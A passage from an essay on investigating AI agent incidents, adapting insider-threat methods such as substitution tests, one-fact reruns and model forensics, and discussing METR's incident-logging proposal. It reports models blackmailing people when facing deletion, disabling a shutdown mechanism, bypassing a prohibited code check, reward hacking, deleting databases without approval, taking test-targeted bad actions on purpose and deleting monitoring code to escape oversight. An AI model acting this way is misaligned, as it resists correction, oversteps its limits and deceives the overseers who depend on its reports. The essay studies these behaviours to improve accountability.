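In the substitution test, an investigator considers whether a competent peer would have done the same thing. This is easier with agents than with people, because the investigator can give other models the same task, instructions and tools. If nearly all of them delete the live databases, the company should look first at the task and the server labels, but if only one does, it should look more closely at that model. Singh and colleagues found that, in one setting, DeepSeek R1 deceived people for a reason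 they did not find in any other model.

The test still has its old weakness, that a bad practice can be common. METR's 44 incidents involve models from several developers. If every model in the comparison skips the approval step, the company learns that the problem is widespread but still has to solve it.

### Deterrence, discipline and the working life

Deterrence depends on a person wanting to keep a job or stay out of prison, and probably nothing similar works on a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating models, describes experiments in which models facing deletion blackmailed people. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after the researchers removed an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its goals. In related work, the models' written reasoning about self-preservation had almost no effect on how often they blackmailed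 someone. A threat of deletion may therefore mean little to a model, and making one could prompt the conduct it was meant to prevent.

Discipline has a similar problem, because a reprimand can influence an agent only while it remains in the text the agent is working from. Mythos 5 paid less attention to a reminder after it had taken a few more actions. Retraining is the nearest substitute, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. But retraining is more like repairing a faulty product than disciplining someone, and it also changes the copies that did nothing wrong.

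An agent has no salary, marriage or missed promotion, so most of the stressors in Shaw and Sellers's critical path don't apply. But models do seem to have tendencies that work somewhat like motives. The *warning shot* post mentions seeking reward, seeking the appearance of success, and laziness. Singh and colleagues traced DeepSeek R1's deception to a wish to be consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had made up and attributed to it. An investigator working from a list of human motives would probably not have thought of that.

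| Practice | Does it carry over? | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Yes | Each run needs one, as well as each agent |
| Least privilege | Yes | The company has to test whether the agent can get around the limits |
| Prompt removal of access | Yes | Credentials go first, including any the agent found, and shutdown comes last |
| Second approver | Yes | The approver should not be a copy of the same model |
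| Logs the actor cannot change | Yes | They have to include the transcript |
| Baseline | With changes | Each model version needs a new one |
| Precursors | With changes | Earlier boundary-breaking takes the place of grievance |
| Interview | With changes | The investigator questions many copies in different words |
| Substitution test | With changes | Other models attempt the same task |
| Deterrence | Doubtful | There is little sign that threats work, and they may backfire |
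| Discipline | Doubtful | Reprimands fade, and retraining affects every copy |
| Motives from a working life | Doubtful | Tendencies such as laziness or reward-seeking are better candidates |

### Model forensics

Model forensics is the study of why a model did something harmful. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on the subject, introduces six simulated work settings in which models behave in worrying ways. For each setting, the researchers first read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations, then tested these, mostly by changing something in the setting and running the model again. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they looked for independent experiments that supported the same explanation.

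In one setting, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its work. The check detected many existing errors in the library, so the model could not save its work until it fixed them all or bypassed the check. In 13% of runs, it used a workaround that its instructions prohibited. Its written reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

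The researchers tested two explanations for the model's use of the workaround. If the model was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it sincerely believed it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The first result could also mean that the model found a long list of errors too difficult rather than too tedious, so the written remarks and the other experiments are needed as further evidence.

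The researchers also tested whether the model knew that the user would object to the workaround. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew to choose a review too narrow to catch the workaround. The model chose a narrow review no more often after cheating than after honest work. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They said they could easily be wrong, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up the workaround.

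*Model Incrimination* also reports that reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend) is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones. The same behavior may therefore need a different explanation in a newer model.

The *warning shot* post distinguishes misalignment, where the system knew it was violating the user's intent and proceeded anyway, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realizing it. Some of the 2026 incidents, such as Mythos 5's recklessness, don't fit neatly into either category.

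### Changing one fact at a time

Investigators can often rerun an AI agent through the same situation with one fact changed, which they can't do with an employee. Singh and colleagues call this by far their most effective way of testing an explanation. They applied it to Kimi K2.5's warnings about the funding pitch. When they replaced the surveillance material with something dull, the warnings dropped from 65% of runs to zero. When they removed only the ethical content, the rate dropped to 35%, and when they also removed several other possible reasons for the warnings, it fell to about 3%.

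The researchers also changed who would receive the email. The model gave a warning in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, 29% when it was a reporter, 23% when it was a regulator and 11% when it was landlords. If ethics alone had driven the warnings, the rates should have been more even. The researchers think the recipient's financial stake also mattered. The model's own explanations were a poor guide to its motives, since it endorsed many at once and ethics was not the one it mentioned most often.

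Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it reduced the warnings once several stronger reasons were gone. An investigator who tested each fact only once might have wrongly dismissed the country as irrelevant.

Suppose an agent deleted the Friday databases without approval. The investigator restarts it 100 times from just before the deletion, in a harmless copy of the system, and it deletes the databases in 30 runs. With clearer server names, that number falls to 2. With the old names but instant approval, it is 29. The agent was probably confused about which server it was on. If the last two results were reversed, the agent would look more like the administrator in a hurry, who knew about the approval step and didn't want to wait.

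Investigators can also look inside a model, as Anthropic did, although its results were only suggestive. They can also search a model's past transcripts to see how often an act recurs, while no employer could review an employee's whole career this way. After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

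### What investigators lose

The method depends heavily on readable reasoning, which can mislead. The *warning shot* post explains that investigators need the chain of thought mainly to come up with explanations worth testing. If future models reason in a form people cannot read, investigators might never think of the right explanation, even if they could test any explanation they wanted.

Reruns also require the company to have kept at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent had been using live websites, the investigator may need another model to simulate the sites' responses, and errors in the simulation may affect the result.

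Even a perfect copy of the agent may behave differently on the next run, because a model's output is partly random. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that describes this as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. If the agent deletes the databases in 30 of 100 reruns, the investigator learns about its tendencies, but the original deletion could still have had an unusual cause.

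A model that helps with an investigation can share the faults of the model under investigation. OpenAI's outside investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack in which other copies of it had taken part. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score the severity of its 44 incidents, seven of which came from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7. There is no sign that the model scored its own incidents leniently, but an organization would not let an employee judge her own disciplinary case.

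A rerun is also a kind of test, and a model that notices this may change its behavior, though the direction is hard to predict. In the funding-pitch experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. The *warning shot* post cites Gemini models that recognized which bad action a test was designed to detect and then took it on purpose.

### Whether closer study usually clears the model

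The post lists ten cases in which worrying behavior turned out to have a more innocent explanation, and it reports that closer study has mostly found such explanations. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They had been unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and they stopped interfering once the instructions made this clear. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to deceive a user by inventing search results. Testers had inserted false claims about Anthropic into the real results, and the model mistook those results for a prompt injection attack.

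The opposite happened with the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic's verdict was harsher in September than in July, and Wijk and colleagues learned of the falsified transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI.

The two sets of cases probably differ because their first interpretations differed. Nearly all of the ten came from artificial tests, where the first interpretation was already alarming, so closer study could not make it much worse. Anthropic started from a lenient interpretation based on what its models had written. In both sets, the first verdict relied too heavily on the most obvious evidence. The ten are also examples the researchers chose to make a point, so they can't show how often worrying behavior is innocent.

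Some of the ten are not very innocent either. One is Claude Mythos Preview's tendency to act too aggressively, which the post attributes to overzealousness in completing the user's goals. In September, Anthropic described actions by the same model as reckless, and it counts recklessness as a form of misalignment. So part of the disagreement is about what to call a model that ignores danger while trying to do what the user wants.

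### METR's proposal

When its maintainers last reviewed the site in June 2026, AI Investigations had files on three incidents, including the Replit and OpenClaw deletions. No one had published a formal investigation of any of them. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents violate people's intentions and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely.

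The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish what happened and why. They would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work.

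For a full investigation, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changed. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry fell well short of this standard because of the limits on it.

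The 44 incidents suggest that there would be plenty to log. METR scores each on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on how hard it tried to avoid detection:

| | Incidents |
|---|---|
| From METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| From public documents (21 from Anthropic, 3 from OpenAI) | 24 |
| Shared anonymously by companies | 2 |
| **Total** | **44** |
| Involved both overreach and deception | 25 |
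| Could have fooled the user even on closer review | 5 |

Routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, according to METR. But the collection can't show how common such conduct is or which developer's models are worst, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, and Anthropic's large share may mostly reflect how much it publishes. METR also says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. Like CERT's collection of sabotage cases, METR's leaves out honest mistakes.

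METR could benefit from its own proposal, since it is an obvious candidate to investigate. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million, partly for work of this kind. But AI companies have a larger conflict of interest when they investigate themselves, and METR's proposal at least lets someone else check their conclusions.

### Whether intent matters if access is limited

Security vendors such as DTEX consider an agent's intent a distraction from its access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes a skeptic with a related objection: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." People built these agents to find weaknesses and put them in flawed or permissive test environments, so calling the agents rogue may obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

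Limiting access helps prevent harm whether the cause is malice or negligence, but it helps less when the job requires dangerous permissions. An agent that manages databases must be able to delete some of them, and a colleague who approves each deletion may have to rely on the agent's description of what the database contains.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, draws a different lesson from the same incidents. He told Scientific American that agents had repeatedly chosen unauthorized routes when these looked useful. Similar behavior has appeared in models from several developers, so it may be hard to eliminate. If so, every company using such agents relies on its access limits having no gaps.

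The best reply to the vendors is that the cause of an incident determines what else the company has to fix. The *warning shot* post describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive measures.

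Sometimes the instructions are at fault. Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one specified tool and broke that rule when the tool was corrupted. It stopped once the researchers told it what to do if the tool failed. A clear prohibition also stopped Opus 4.7, but reminders were less effective with Mythos 5, so its developer had to examine its training. Replit's agent needed tighter permissions.

If an agent deletes databases on a Friday, the company can cut off the agent that night without knowing why it deleted them. The company will need a good idea of the cause before it restores the agent's access or gives the same access to another copy of the agent.
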